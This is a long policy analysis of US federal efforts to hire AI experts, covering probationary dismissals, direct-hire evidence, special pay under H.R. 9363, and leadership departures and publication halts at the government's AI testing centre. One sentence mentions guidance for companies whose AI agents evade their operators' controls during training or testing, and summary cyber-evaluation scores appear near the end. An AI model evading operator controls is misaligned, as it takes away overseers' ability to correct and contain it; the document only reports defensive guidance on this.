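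In mid-February 2025, Trump administration officials at OPM told agency leaders to begin dismissing staff on probation, according to CBS News. Bloomberg Government's *Homeland Security Axes Hundreds in Trump Federal Workforce Cuts* (2025) reported that the Department of Homeland Security laid off more than 400 people that week. More than 130 of them worked at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and ten in the department's science directorate.

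The dismissals came at a bad time for the AI hiring drive. The April and November 2024 totals suggest that around 100 people joined between those months. Unless they had earlier federal service, they had been in their jobs for less than a year when the dismissals began. No public count shows how many of them left. Werner wrote in a March 2026 blog update that the status of the AI Corps had changed significantly, but a blog is weak evidence of what happened to the team.

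Several groups sued over the dismissals. Courts ordered some agencies to take dismissed staff back, but the Supreme Court put those orders on hold. In September 2025 a federal court in California ruled that OPM had no authority to direct other agencies to dismiss their probationary employees, and the government appealed.

Meanwhile, the rules for probationary employees had become harsher. An executive order of April 24, 2025, introduced the public-interest test that appears in NIST's vacancy notice. Agencies no longer have to tell dismissed probationary employees what was wrong with their performance or conduct. In December 2025, OPM proposed to hear appeals itself, in place of the Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB), and to allow them only on narrow grounds, such as discrimination based on party politics or marital status. Until that rule is final, according to OPM, dismissed probationary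 employees have no right of appeal.

GAO also used OPM's 2025 records to measure staff departures at 11 large agencies with health or safety missions. About 19% of probationary employees left, compared with 15% of all employees. The figures were 17.7% and 10.8% at Homeland Security, and 34% and 19% at the Department of Energy. By contrast, the Interior Department lost a smaller share of its probationary employees (22%) than of its whole staff (31%).

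Of the probationers who left, 78.6% went voluntarily and 17.8% involuntarily, and the split for all departing staff was nearly the same. Multiplying these shares by the departure rates implies that agencies forced out roughly 3.4% of their probationers and 2.7% of all employees. Probationers were legally easier to dismiss, but resignations account for most of the difference in departure rates between them and all employees. Some who resigned probably expected to lose their jobs anyway, but OPM's data don't identify them. The data also mix new recruits with employees who were on probation because they had just become managers, and they don't show how many people agencies later rehired.

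The pattern was similar among technology staff. According to OPM figures reported by MeriTalk, the government laid off 435 IT and telecommunications workers, while 8,910 took the deferred resignation offer, under which employees agreed to leave. Across government, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) counted more than 387,000 departures and about 123,000 hires between the inauguration and early March 2026. Hinton's reminder about direct hire came ten months after the first dismissals. A faster route into government is less attractive to candidates who have watched agencies dismiss their newest recruits and who would themselves have to serve a year's probation.

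### Does direct hire work?

The most thorough study is MSPB's *Direct-Hire Authority Under 5 U.S.C. § 3304* (2021). It uses federal personnel records from fiscal 2014 to 2018 to compare direct hires with people who joined the competitive service by other routes. It also draws on a 2019 questionnaire answered by personnel chiefs at 19 agencies, and on interviews and focus groups with personnel staff. The records end just before OPM issued the science and cyber grants, so the study includes no hires under those grants or the AI grant.

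Agencies used section 3304 for almost 7,000 appointments in fiscal 2018, around 6% of competitive hiring. The share was 27% when counting the separate direct-hire powers that Congress has given the Defense Department and others. Almost two-thirds of the section 3304 hires in the five years were in medical jobs. Direct hire accounted for 86% of competitive appointments for nurses and 22% for IT specialists. The overall averages therefore mostly reflect medical hiring, and the IT figures are a better guide to AI posts.

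MSPB found that direct hires were more likely than other hires to leave within three years, but not when it compared people in the same occupation. Direct hires in IT were about as likely as other IT hires to be 30 or under (14% compared with 15%) and more likely to be women (28% compared with 20%). The higher share of women might reflect better recruiting, or it might reflect which agencies and posts used direct hire, since vacancies were not randomly assigned to a hiring route.

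Of the 19 personnel chiefs, 15 said the authority improved the quality of new hires, 14 said it made hiring more timely, and 18 said it helped them hire people they had actively recruited. These are the opinions of the offices that run the process, and MSPB warned that some may have had other direct-hire powers in mind. MSPB didn't measure new hires' job performance, so the claim that quality improved is untested apart from the retention figures.

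Speed should be easier to check, but OPM doesn't collect the necessary data. A fair test would compare the days taken to fill similar posts in the same agency with and without direct hire. According to the description of OPM's *Time-to-Hire data*, 24 agencies report their number of hires and average times for several stages of hiring, but the description doesn't mention a breakdown by hiring authority. The government-wide average was 101.2 days in fiscal 2023, one day longer than in 2022 and four days longer than in 2021, according to FEDmanager's *Dashboard Gives Insight into Federal Government Hiring Timelines*.

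That rise is not evidence against direct hire. If section 3304 still covers about 6% of hires and saves 30 days on each, it lowers the average by less than two days, which other changes could easily hide. The Federation of American Scientists (2024), a Washington policy group, split the average into 55 days up to the candidate's acceptance and 46 days from acceptance to the first day at work. Direct hire can shorten only the first part. Eight of MSPB's 19 personnel chiefs said security clearance delays were a hindrance even when they used direct hire, and six said the same of the length of the hiring process.

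Some of the delay comes from managers not knowing what the law allows. The Federation also found that 26% of hiring managers in fiscal 2024 didn't know about the hiring flexibilities available to them. A manager who has never heard of the direct-hire authority for AI posts will use the ordinary procedure.

GAO's *Federal Hiring* recommended that OPM use information about hiring authorities to decide which to refine, merge, abolish or extend to other agencies. OPM agreed, and in March 2024 it pointed to its new and wider direct-hire grants. Those grants extend authorities but don't show that the existing ones work. MSPB put another study of direct hire on its research agenda for 2022 to 2026 but doesn't appear to have published one. The evidence suggests that direct hire saves some time before the offer and does no visible harm to retention, at least for the jobs MSPB studied. There is no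 comparable evidence for AI posts.

### Veterans, merit and favouritism

Veterans lose their preference under direct hire, and critics argue that fewer of them get jobs as a result. In MSPB's data, veterans made up 22% of direct hires and 50% of other competitive hires. Much of that gap comes from differences in occupation, because agencies use direct hire for many nurses and hardly any clerical or manual workers. MSPB tried to adjust for occupation and concluded that direct hire brought in relatively more veterans in professional jobs and fewer in administrative ones.

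The claim about professional jobs doesn't follow from MSPB's numbers. MSPB found that 54% of the veterans who joined by direct hire went into professional jobs, compared with 9% of the veterans who joined by other routes. The comparison requires the share of new professionals who were veterans, which these percentages don't show.

The claim about administrative jobs is better supported, and it matters more for AI posts because IT specialists belong to that category. Of every 100 direct hires, 22 are veterans, about six of them in administrative jobs. Roughly 21 or 22 of the 100 jobs are administrative, so veterans fill a little under 30% of those. Of every 100 hires by other routes, 50 are veterans, 18 or 19 of them in administrative jobs. At most 52 of the 100 jobs are administrative, so veterans fill at least about 35% of those. The mix of jobs within the category could still explain part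 of the remaining gap, but MSPB's figures give veterans some reason for concern.

OPM replies that agencies should select qualified veterans as they find them, just as they would anyone else. Its guidance to take applicants in roughly the order they apply is partly meant to protect veterans. MSPB found that this instruction appears in OPM's approval letters and a 2018 memo, but not in the statute, the regulations or the handbook that personnel staff mostly use. Many officials may not know about it.

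The same instruction makes it harder to hire on merit. Under federal law, selection should depend on relative ability, but taking applicants in order ignores differences in ability among those who qualify. It also favours people who watch the government's job site over those an agency recruits, because a good researcher persuaded to apply in the second week is behind everyone who applied in the first. OPM advises agencies to contact outside sources on the day the notice appears and to set a pass mark high enough that anyone above it would be a good choice. For an evaluation post, that could mean a practical test in which candidates find the fault in a broken benchmark, though the team would have to write and mark the test.

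Defenders of direct hire can also argue that the ranking it removes was never very good. The Federation of American Scientists found that 90% of competitive announcements open to the public relied only on applicants' self-ratings and a résumé review by personnel staff. This argument was strong in 2024 but is weaker now that OPM has ended self-rating and requires a proper assessment, because an agency that chooses direct hire may be giving up a more useful comparison of applicants.

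Favouritism is harder to assess, because MSPB's researchers compared age, sex, race, veteran status and retention, and none of these statistics could show whether a manager had hired friends or political allies. Some members of MSPB's focus groups said managers could use direct hire to "get around" veterans' preference, and others thought internal candidates got less consideration. They also believed it led to more discrimination complaints and more turnover among new hires, though the personnel records didn't support the claim about turnover. The personnel chiefs were mostly neutral on whether direct hire affected merit.

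The public notice is the main protection against that, but some agencies would like to drop it. Six of the 19 personnel chiefs called it a hindrance, and agencies complained that it brings in more applications to process and doesn't suit targeted recruitment. An AI testing body has a stronger reason than most agencies to keep it, because unadvertised jobs would give outsiders another cause to doubt its findings.

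OPM has been promoting pooled recruitment as another way to save time. It assesses candidates once and gives agencies the names of those who pass, partly through a programme called the US Tech Force. *Current OPM Cross-Government Hiring Actions* (Kupor, 2026) listed 3,529 qualified candidates in June 2026, 1,829 of them in digital and technology fields. CDO Magazine reported that by August OPM's director, Kupor, was telling agencies to use these shared lists where they could. Pooling keeps the assessment that direct hire drops, and the hiring manager doesn't control who passes. But OPM tests for fields such as software engineering, data science and AI in general, so CAISI would still have to find out whether a candidate can design an evaluation.

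## Paying above the federal scale: the bill for fifteen technical experts

Direct hire and shared lists of candidates can speed up a job offer by a few weeks, but they don't change the salary. The Frontier Assessment post that NIST advertised in February 2026 paid at most $197,200. In June, Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced a bill that would let the Commerce Department pay up to 15 of CAISI's technical experts as much as $95,000 more than that.

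The bill, H.R. 9363, would also write CAISI into law for the first time and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The official record, U.S. Congress' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), lists Obernolte and four colleagues, one of them a Democrat, at its introduction on June 18. The American Institute of Physics' tracker page, *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), lists seven co-sponsors, two of them Democrats.

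### The vice president's salary as a ceiling

The pay clause is in the text the committee took up a week later, the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026). It would let the Secretary of Commerce appoint up to 15 scientists, engineers and other professionals without regard to the laws on federal appointments, job classification and pay. The Secretary could set their basic pay at any rate up to "the highest total annual compensation payable" under section 104 of title 3 of the U.S. Code, which governs the vice president's salary, officially about $292,300 in 2026. (Congress has held the vice president's actual pay below that for years, but OPM uses the official rate when it applies pay limits to other staff.)

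The clause raises pay and also sets aside the laws on appointments, so the Secretary could fill these posts without advertising them, which NIST can't do even under direct hire. That would make it easy to offer a job to a particular researcher. But it would also mean that the best-paid people at a body that needs to look impartial could be hired without public competition, and the bill provides no substitute, such as review by an outside panel.

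The limit is loosely drafted. It covers appointments "under this subsection", which also contains the Secretary's general power to appoint the centre's officers and employees. Read literally, it would cap the entire staff at 15. Nobody seems to read it that way. Obernolte treated it as a cap on technical experts, and NIST has operated since 2022 under a statute with the same flaw while employing thousands of people.

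### The power NIST already has

That statute is section 275 of title 15, reproduced in GovInfo's *Hiring critical technical experts*. It gives the Secretary the same power over NIST staff in nearly the same words, with the same pay ceiling and the same limit of 15. The provision began as section 305 of a House bill to reauthorise NIST, set out in the House Science Committee's *National Institute of Standards and Technology for the Future Act of 2021* (2022). Congress enacted it on August 9, 2022, in the CHIPS and Science Act. It expires five years after that date, in August 2027, according to Justia's *2024 U.S. Code* (2024).

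The Commerce Department can already pay 15 people at NIST up to the vice president's salary, and nothing in section 275 stops it from using all 15 positions for CAISI. The bill would give CAISI 15 positions that it wouldn't have to share with NIST's chemists and physicists, available for five years after enactment. This would help CAISI, but much less than if NIST had no such authority.

NIST doesn't appear to have published how many of the existing positions it has filled. The evidence that CAISI has made little use of them is weak. The February vacancy offered NIST's ordinary pay bands, but an agency would probably use this authority to hire someone it had already chosen, not to advertise an open position. A Senate bill, S. 3952, would expand the authority, according to the copy on GovInfo, so some senators evidently think it is worth having.

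H.R. 9363 is hard to judge without knowing how many of NIST's existing 15 places are filled. CAISI needs more if they are all taken, but if most are empty, another 15 won't do much until someone finds out why. NIST may not have the money, for instance, or its managers may not want two people in the same job to earn very different salaries. The bill would help a little by requiring the Secretary to report to Congress each year on gaps in the centre's staff and recommend ways to recruit and keep people.

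### Other ways to pay more, and who must agree

Besides the expert authority, federal law provides several ways to pay above the ordinary scale. They differ a good deal in who has to approve the money.

| Tool | Who approves it | What it allows | Approximate limit in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special rates | OPM, at the agency's request | Higher basic pay for a whole group of hard-to-fill posts | $197,200 |
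| Critical position pay | OPM, after consulting the White House budget office | Higher basic pay for a post that needs exceptional expertise | Normally $228,000, or $253,100 in exceptional cases |
| Recruitment or retention incentive | The agency, with OPM's consent for unusually large payments | Normally up to 25% of basic pay for each year of service | Overall pay cap |
| Expert authority | The Secretary of Commerce | Basic pay set person by person, for up to 15 people | $292,300 |

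The overall pay cap limits most federal employees to about $253,100 in combined salary, bonuses and incentives per calendar year. An agency must hold any excess until the next year. Some senior staff have a higher cap, equal to the vice president's official salary.

Special rates don't help with senior evaluators. The rates are capped at $197,200, which is already the top of NIST's advertised range, so they could only raise pay for people lower on the scale. They suit an agency that can't fill a large number of similar jobs in one city, such as nursing or junior engineering jobs.

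Critical position pay comes closer to what CAISI needs. The agency must show that the post requires an extremely high level of expertise, that it is critical to an important mission, and that the higher salary is necessary to get or keep an exceptionally well-qualified person. Only the president can approve a rate above $253,100, and the whole government may have no more than 800 critical-pay posts at a time. Critical pay doesn't change the hiring procedure, so the candidate must still come in through competitive or direct hire. Under the expert authority, the Secretary alone decides both the appointment and the salary. For a candidate who already has an offer from a lab, that probably matters more than the extra $39,000.

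Incentives are the easiest to use because the agency itself can normally approve them. An evaluator on $197,200 with a 25% incentive would receive $246,500 a year. That is $45,800 below the bill's ceiling, about half the gap without the incentive. Commerce could offer this without any new law. However, a new recruit must agree to stay for a set period and may have to repay part of the incentive if she leaves early. The payment also doesn't count towards her pension.

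At the bill's ceiling of $292,300, a cybersecurity researcher would earn 23% less than the bottom of OpenAI's June salary range for that role ($380,000 to $500,000) and 42% less than the top. At NIST's advertised maximum, she would earn 48% less than the bottom of the range. These comparisons exclude equity.

The pay ceiling would be slightly less than 25% below the bottom of OpenAI's range, so the gap would be just within the 25% that Stern's biologists gave up, on average, for the freedom to publish. But H.R. 9363 doesn't promise that freedom. The centre's director could decide whether to publish an evaluation, and could release information from a company only with the company's consent. A researcher who wants to publish under their own name would have to ask CAISI what its practice is.

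### What fifteen experts would cost

Paying fifteen people at the ceiling would cost about $4.4 million a year in salaries. Congress gave CAISI "up to $10 million" for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reported that the centre received the same amount in each of the two previous years. The Institute for Progress put the centre's total budget at about $15 million, so it probably had some money from elsewhere. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to* put the annual $10 million at about one-eighth of the budget of the centre's British counterpart.

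The $55 million mentioned in some accounts of the 2026 budget appears to be for NIST's AI research and measurement work as a whole, so it is a poor guide to what CAISI can spend on salaries.

H.R. 9363 would authorise $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2032, and Obernolte wants $100 million. An authorisation is only permission, since Congress must still appropriate the money each year and may appropriate less. (The dates don't quite fit together either. The whole section would lapse five years after enactment, so if Congress passed it in December 2026, most of fiscal 2032 would fall after the centre's legal basis had gone.)

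| Annual budget | Share taken by 15 experts at the ceiling | Extra cost of paying them $292,300 instead of $197,200, as a share | Left for everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million (fiscal 2026) | 44% | 14% | $5.6 million |
| $20 million (the bill) | 22% | 7% | $15.6 million |
| $100 million (Obernolte's figure) | 4% | 1% | $95.6 million |

These figures exclude benefits. With a $10 million budget, money is the obstacle. If CAISI had all 15 places, it could legally fill them, but it would then have $5.6 million for the remaining staff, computing and overheads. With a $100 million budget, the limit of 15 matters far more. CAISI could afford many more experts at the pay ceiling, but it would have to put everyone after the fifteenth on ordinary pay or use one of the other tools. That could cause trouble within a team, because an employee earning $197,200 has a new reason to consider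 working at the labs if a newcomer running the same kind of evaluation earns $292,300.

Obernolte offered two amendments when the committee considered the bill on June 25, 2026, but withdrew both. One would have raised the authorisation to $100 million. The other, the House Science Committee's *Amendment to the Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (2026), would have struck the sentence limiting the appointments to 15 but left the pay ceiling in place.

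He called $20 million "insufficient" for the centre's work, Roll Call reported, but conceded that nobody yet knew how much money or how many experts it would need. He expected to have a better idea by the time the bill was ready for the House floor. The chairman, Brian Babin, also favoured more money but didn't want the authorisation to endanger the bill's progress. The senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, said she would have supported the $100 million.

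The House Science Committee's record shows that members added to the centre's work by accepting amendments on standards for AI agents, research into explaining how models work, and tracking AI systems that do AI research by themselves. They then approved the bill 29 to 0. The unanimous vote is good evidence that both parties want CAISI to exist, but weaker evidence that they will fund it, because the committee had put off the question of money and doesn't control appropriations.

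### Kratsios on recruitment

Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the committee the following month that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more" resources, after Obernolte asked whether it had enough. He said it is difficult to recruit people into government, and harder still to recruit experts in testing and evaluation, who could easily earn more at a company. He wanted an organisation that could attract talented people for "tours of duty", which he said would take resources. FedScoop's account does not report him endorsing the $100 million or any particular salary.

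Kratsios had changed his emphasis since January, when, according to MeriTalk, he said CAISI should concentrate on what NIST is good at, by which he meant standards. By July he was describing model testing as important work that needed people and money. The hearing took place the week OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, and Obernolte cited the attack as a reason for urgency. Kratsios may have changed his mind earlier, though, and for other reasons.

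His idea of tours of duty makes the pay gap easier to close. A researcher may accept $90,000 less for two years when she wouldn't accept it for a career, particularly if the experience makes her more valuable afterwards. But CAISI would have to recruit again every two or three years, and hiring delays would do more harm with faster turnover.

Kratsios asked for resources. Even with $100 million, an agency can't offer a salary of $292,300 without special authority, but Commerce already has permission to pay that much to 15 people at NIST. His answer therefore fits the view that CAISI's first problem is its budget. However, this was a short exchange at a hearing, and he may not have had the existing authority in mind.

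### Special pay at Homeland Security

The Department of Homeland Security has tried special pay for technical staff on a much larger scale. Congress authorised a separate personnel system for the department's cybersecurity workers in December 2014, but the department did not open it, as the Cybersecurity Talent Management System, until November 2021.

Under this system, the department tests applicants' cybersecurity skills and sets pay according to those skills and what other employers offer, instead of using the post's grade as usual. Pay is again normally capped at the vice president's salary, but a higher range, which reached $332,100 in 2021, is available in limited circumstances.

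The department planned to hire 150 people this way in 2022 and fell short. Pay can't have been the only problem, because the new ceiling was far above the ordinary one. Candidates still had to pass an unfamiliar set of tests and then a background investigation, and managers had to learn a system unlike any other in the department.

New recruits also serve an initial three-year period that works much like probation. When the department began dismissing probationary staff in February 2025, the system was little more than three years old, so almost everyone who had entered government through it was still in that period. People who had left companies for these jobs therefore had very little job security, despite their good salaries.

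In 2025 the department's inspector general found that its cybersecurity agency had paid retention incentives to employees whose jobs didn't qualify for them. Those payments were separate from the talent system, but the same mistake is possible under any power that lets managers choose who gets paid more. The expert clause in H.R. 9363 has no eligibility test beyond the words "scientific, engineering, and professional", and its main safeguard is that 15 appointments are few enough for someone to check.

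CAISI probably wouldn't face the same seven-year delay, because Homeland Security had to design an entire personnel system, with its own tests, pay structure and regulations. The Secretary of Commerce could use the expert clause as soon as the centre had a candidate and the money. But Homeland Security's tests gave it a way to tell good applicants from ones who only seemed good, and CAISI would need its own way of doing that.

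### The bill at the end of 2026

H.R. 9363 seems to have gone no further than the committee. An August copy of the bill tracker Modern Action still listed the 29–0 vote as the latest action, and AIP's page lists nothing after it. Unless both chambers pass the bill before the new Congress meets on January 3, 2027, it will lapse and a member will have to introduce it again. The committee approved a bill with almost the same purpose in September 2024, at the session described in Tech Policy Press' *Nine AI Bills Pass US House Science Space and Technology Committee*, but it lapsed when that Congress ended.

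The pay clause could also pass as part of a broader bill. In June 2026, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, were drafting a framework that combined a statute for CAISI with rules for frontier models and limits on state AI laws. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the draft would give the centre $300 million over fiscal 2027 to 2029 and let it pay critical technical experts more than the usual federal limits. In late November, House Republicans still hoped that an AI bill from the summer would pass before January 3, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026), a Russian newspaper report. The report puts CAISI's share at $100 million a year for the same three years, so it is almost certainly describing the broader bill and not H.R. 9363.

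In that package, higher pay for evaluators depends on a dispute over limits on state laws. Democrats and civil society groups objected to those limits, but few objected to CAISI's salaries. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act, her bill with Obernolte, so that it would override only weaker state laws, and that she might go ahead without him. Democrats will control both chambers from January. Lofgren's support for $100 million suggests that this needn't hurt CAISI's budget, but the new leaders will have their own AI bills and may not start with this one.

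The existing expert authority expires on August 9, 2027. Unless Congress extends or replaces it by then, the Secretary will no longer be able to use it to appoint anyone at NIST at the vice president's rate of pay.

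## Departures and halted publication at the US AI testing centre

Special pay would help CAISI recruit, but a candidate would also want to know who will run the centre in a year and whether she could publish her findings. CAISI has had three names since 2023, and three people led it between April and July 2026. In June 2026, White House officials reportedly told it to stop publishing model assessments. CAISI doesn't appear to have released figures on its headcount, resignations or refused job offers, so the effect of these events on hiring mostly has to be inferred.

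### The first team and the cuts of 2025

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023. According to the EA Crux Project's wiki page *US AI Safety Institute*, Elizabeth Kelly became the institute's director in February 2024 and Elham Tabassi was its chief technology officer. The best-known technical recruit was Paul Christiano, who had led OpenAI's work on alignment (getting models to do what their developers intend) and became the institute's head of AI safety.

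Kelly left in February 2025, soon after President Trump took office. New presidents usually replace the people who run such bodies, so her departure is weak evidence of a retention problem. Later that month, Axios reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss about 500 probationary employees across the agency. The report must have worried the institute's staff. The institute was little more than a year old, so many of its recruits from outside government were probably still on probation. NIST doesn't appear to have published how many of them left.

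On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) described the new centre as "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science". It was to be industry's main government contact for testing and joint research, according to a summary by SSTI, a nonprofit that follows technology policy. In a March 2026 slide presentation, NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for the centre. Two covered spreading American AI at home and abroad, one covered tracking competition with China, and two covered deploying American AI securely and protecting it from adversaries.

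CAISI's testing seems to have continued much as it had before the 2025 renaming, according to two sources familiar with its role who spoke to Transformer, an AI policy publication, in July 2026 for *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Christiano was still head of AI safety that month. He had stayed through a change of president and a change of mission, though he could surely have found a better-paid job at a lab. A researcher who had joined a safety institute might reasonably feel that her employer had changed its purpose, and Christiano is only one person, but his staying is some evidence against the idea that the renaming drove the technical staff away.

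The name changed again in 2026, after an executive order told agencies to write "super intelligence", or SI, in place of "artificial intelligence" in official communications. CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The tasks listed on the centre's NIST web page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, are nearly the same as those SSTI summarised in 2025, with SI in place of AI, so the renaming barely changed the mission. It may be a small nuisance for researchers who publish, since their official papers must now use a term that most colleagues outside government don't use in that sense.

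### Two directors in three months

Collin Burns, an AI researcher who had worked at Anthropic, became head of CAISI in April 2026 and left the post four days later. The Wall Street Journal reported in June that the White House had abruptly asked him to resign, in an article that also ran in Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Some officials thought the request stemmed from the administration's feud with Anthropic, and Transformer also attributed it partly to hostility towards the company. Several news organisations reported the removal, so there is little doubt that it happened. The motive is less certain, because accounts of it come from unnamed officials and the administration doesn't appear to have explained its decision.

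Burns's case is evidence that CAISI's problem is not mainly pay. The centre attracted a respected researcher with experience at a frontier lab, then lost him for reasons unrelated to salary. If the reported motive is right, his departure could also deter the people CAISI most needs, because many experienced evaluators work at the labs. An Anthropic employee considering a government job may have to give up company shares to take it, and could conclude that the company's relations with the White House might end her new job within a week.

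That conclusion would be too strong for most posts. A director is far more exposed to politics than someone who builds benchmarks, and there are no reports of the White House removing ordinary technical staff for having worked at Anthropic. But NIST's new recruits have little job protection in their first year, so they would depend on their managers' goodwill, and Burns would have been the most senior of those managers.

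Chris Fall replaced him. Fall had directed the Energy Department's Office of Science, spent three years as a vice president at the research organisation MITRE, and then advised the deputy secretary of commerce (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026). He was an experienced manager of government science, though not a specialist in testing AI models. He resigned in July, after three months. The Commerce Department confirmed his departure but gave no reason (Financial Express, *Who is Arvind Raman?*, 2026).

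A department official said that everyone had understood Fall's appointment to be temporary from the start. This is plausible, since the department had to replace Burns in a hurry, though officials have an obvious interest in describing an early exit that way. In a letter to Lutnick, Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with China, first wrote that Fall had resigned but later asked why the White House had "abruptly ousted" both directors (Khanna, 2026). There is good evidence that Burns was ousted, but little evidence that Fall was.

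Arvind Raman, the director of NIST and a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, became the centre's acting head. He had already spent some weeks looking at candidates for the permanent post, and in July Commerce officials expected to name someone within weeks. The centre still had no permanent director on November 8, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), and the department doesn't appear to have named one by early December.

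As acting head, Raman can keep the work going, but he also has to run the rest of NIST. He can't reliably tell candidates what their team will be working on in a year, because the next director may have other plans. Senior researchers often choose a job partly for the person they will work under, and CAISI can't yet tell them who that will be. No candidate has publicly said they turned CAISI down for this reason, so the link to recruitment is an inference, though a fairly safe one.

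### The instruction to stop publishing

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an executive order on AI and security. It directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to create a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of advanced models. It also let the NSA's director decide when to share those assessments with AI developers and researchers.

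A week later, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the government carried out the order. The only official it named was Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, who advises the president on cybersecurity. The newspaper cited unnamed people familiar with the matter. A White House spokeswoman praised Cairncross and said the administration was working closely together, but didn't address the instruction. CAISI continued to test models internally.

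Earlier, in May, CAISI had removed an announcement about testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI from its website. According to the Journal's sources, the White House ordered the removal while it finished the executive order.

Officials could have had good reasons to halt publication. A detailed account of what a model can do in a cyberattack may help attackers, and the government was about to start measuring the same capabilities in secret. But some officials suspected that Cairncross and his allies wanted more control over testing, and complained that the order gave a new group the work CAISI was already doing. Both explanations may be partly true.

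How the halt began probably matters more for recruitment than how long it lasted. A pause of a few weeks does a researcher little harm. But CAISI can't match the labs' pay, so it relies partly on the appeal of publishing, and every later candidate knows that a White House official can stop publication at short notice. The executive order could have a more lasting effect if more cyber testing moves into the classified process, because the people who do it will need security clearances and won't be able to show their results to a future employer. So far this is only a possibility, because CAISI's stated job is still to lead unclassified evaluations.

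In June, Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios asking them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible" (Budd, 2026). His letter came before August, when the Associated Press said Congress first raised questions. Budd accepted that the NSA's expertise was important but argued that public findings help other researchers and warn American businesses about security flaws in Chinese models.

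In his letter of August 13, Khanna made the narrower complaint, citing a press report, that CAISI's latest assessments of Chinese models no longer covered propaganda and censorship. Under the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, CAISI was supposed to research the subject and publish evaluations "as appropriate", which leaves officials plenty of discretion. It isn't clear whether CAISI's staff ran those tests and withheld the results or didn't run them. The difference matters to prospective evaluators because any testing body has to choose what to measure, but researchers have a good reason to leave if their unwelcome results go unpublished.

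### What CAISI has published since June

Several pieces of CAISI's work have appeared since the June instruction, so the Associated Press's November report that the centre "has stopped publishing its research" is too broad.

The first was the GLM-5.2 assessment, on July 17. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) followed six days later. The US centre and its British counterpart jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on the 32-step network attack that AISI had used for Claude Mythos Preview. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models, and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. On ExploitBench, it never achieved the most serious kind of exploit, which lets an attacker run any code on the target. The leading American models achieved this kind of exploit on an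 average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

The assessment came only a week after Moonshot released Kimi K3, and in the same week that Fall's resignation became public. CAISI's technical staff could evidently still work quickly while the leadership was changing, at least with British help. However, they had to be selective, and their estimate of the model's overall cyber score is less precise than those for other models because it relies on a single benchmark.

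CAISI later published other kinds of work. In October it issued ten voluntary practices, written with the NSA and CISA, for companies whose AI agents evade their operators' controls during training or testing. According to Executive Gov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, the practices drew partly on CAISI's experience running secure tests. On October 28, the company Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions and the first benchmark from its partnership with CAISI. On November 24, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invited public comment on a draft about measuring uplift, the extra ability a person gains from using an AI system.

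| Date in 2026 | Publication | Type of work |
|---|---|---|
| July 17 | GLM-5.2 | Assessment of a Chinese model |
| July 23, updated August 12 | Kimi K3, with AISI | Assessment of a Chinese model |
| October | Incident practices, with the NSA and CISA | Guidance for companies |
| October 28 | DualChem, released by Scale AI | Benchmark, with results for about 30 models |
| November 24 | Measuring uplift | Draft guidance on methods |

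The July releases mean that officials had either lifted the halt by then or allowed exceptions for Chinese models. Exceptions seem somewhat more likely, because both assessments concern Chinese models and the Action Plan had asked for such work. The government may also have settled the publication question when it set its new testing rules. The White House finished a voluntary testing framework in August but had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so outsiders can't check whether it covers publication.

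CAISI had largely stopped issuing separate reports on American models long before Cairncross intervened in June, so his instruction does not explain their absence. The model evaluations that NIST lists between the centre's 2025 renaming and the halt were of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The last listed joint tests of American models, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, date from late 2024. CAISI does still publish American models' scores for comparison, though.

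As of early December 2026, CAISI is publishing again, but mostly guidance and methods. It doesn't appear to have released a model assessment since the one on Kimi K3, so the Associated Press was nearly right about assessments, though wrong about research in general. CAISI could still attract a statistician who wants to write about how to measure AI systems, but someone who wants to publish the first independent findings on a new American model would do better elsewhere.

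Partnerships are one way to publish results, but they may do less for the careers of CAISI's own staff. Scale released DualChem, and its research lead, who had worked alongside CAISI, explained the findings in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. The Kimi K3 assessment names no authors.

### Closer to the White House

On October 12, The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. They would report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to a Reuters summary carried by CNA. A senior Commerce official said that Lutnick had invited the two men six months earlier to help manage CAISI. That would have been around the time of Burns's removal. A White House official said that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown that CAISI's leaders needed to be closer to the president's decisions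 on AI.

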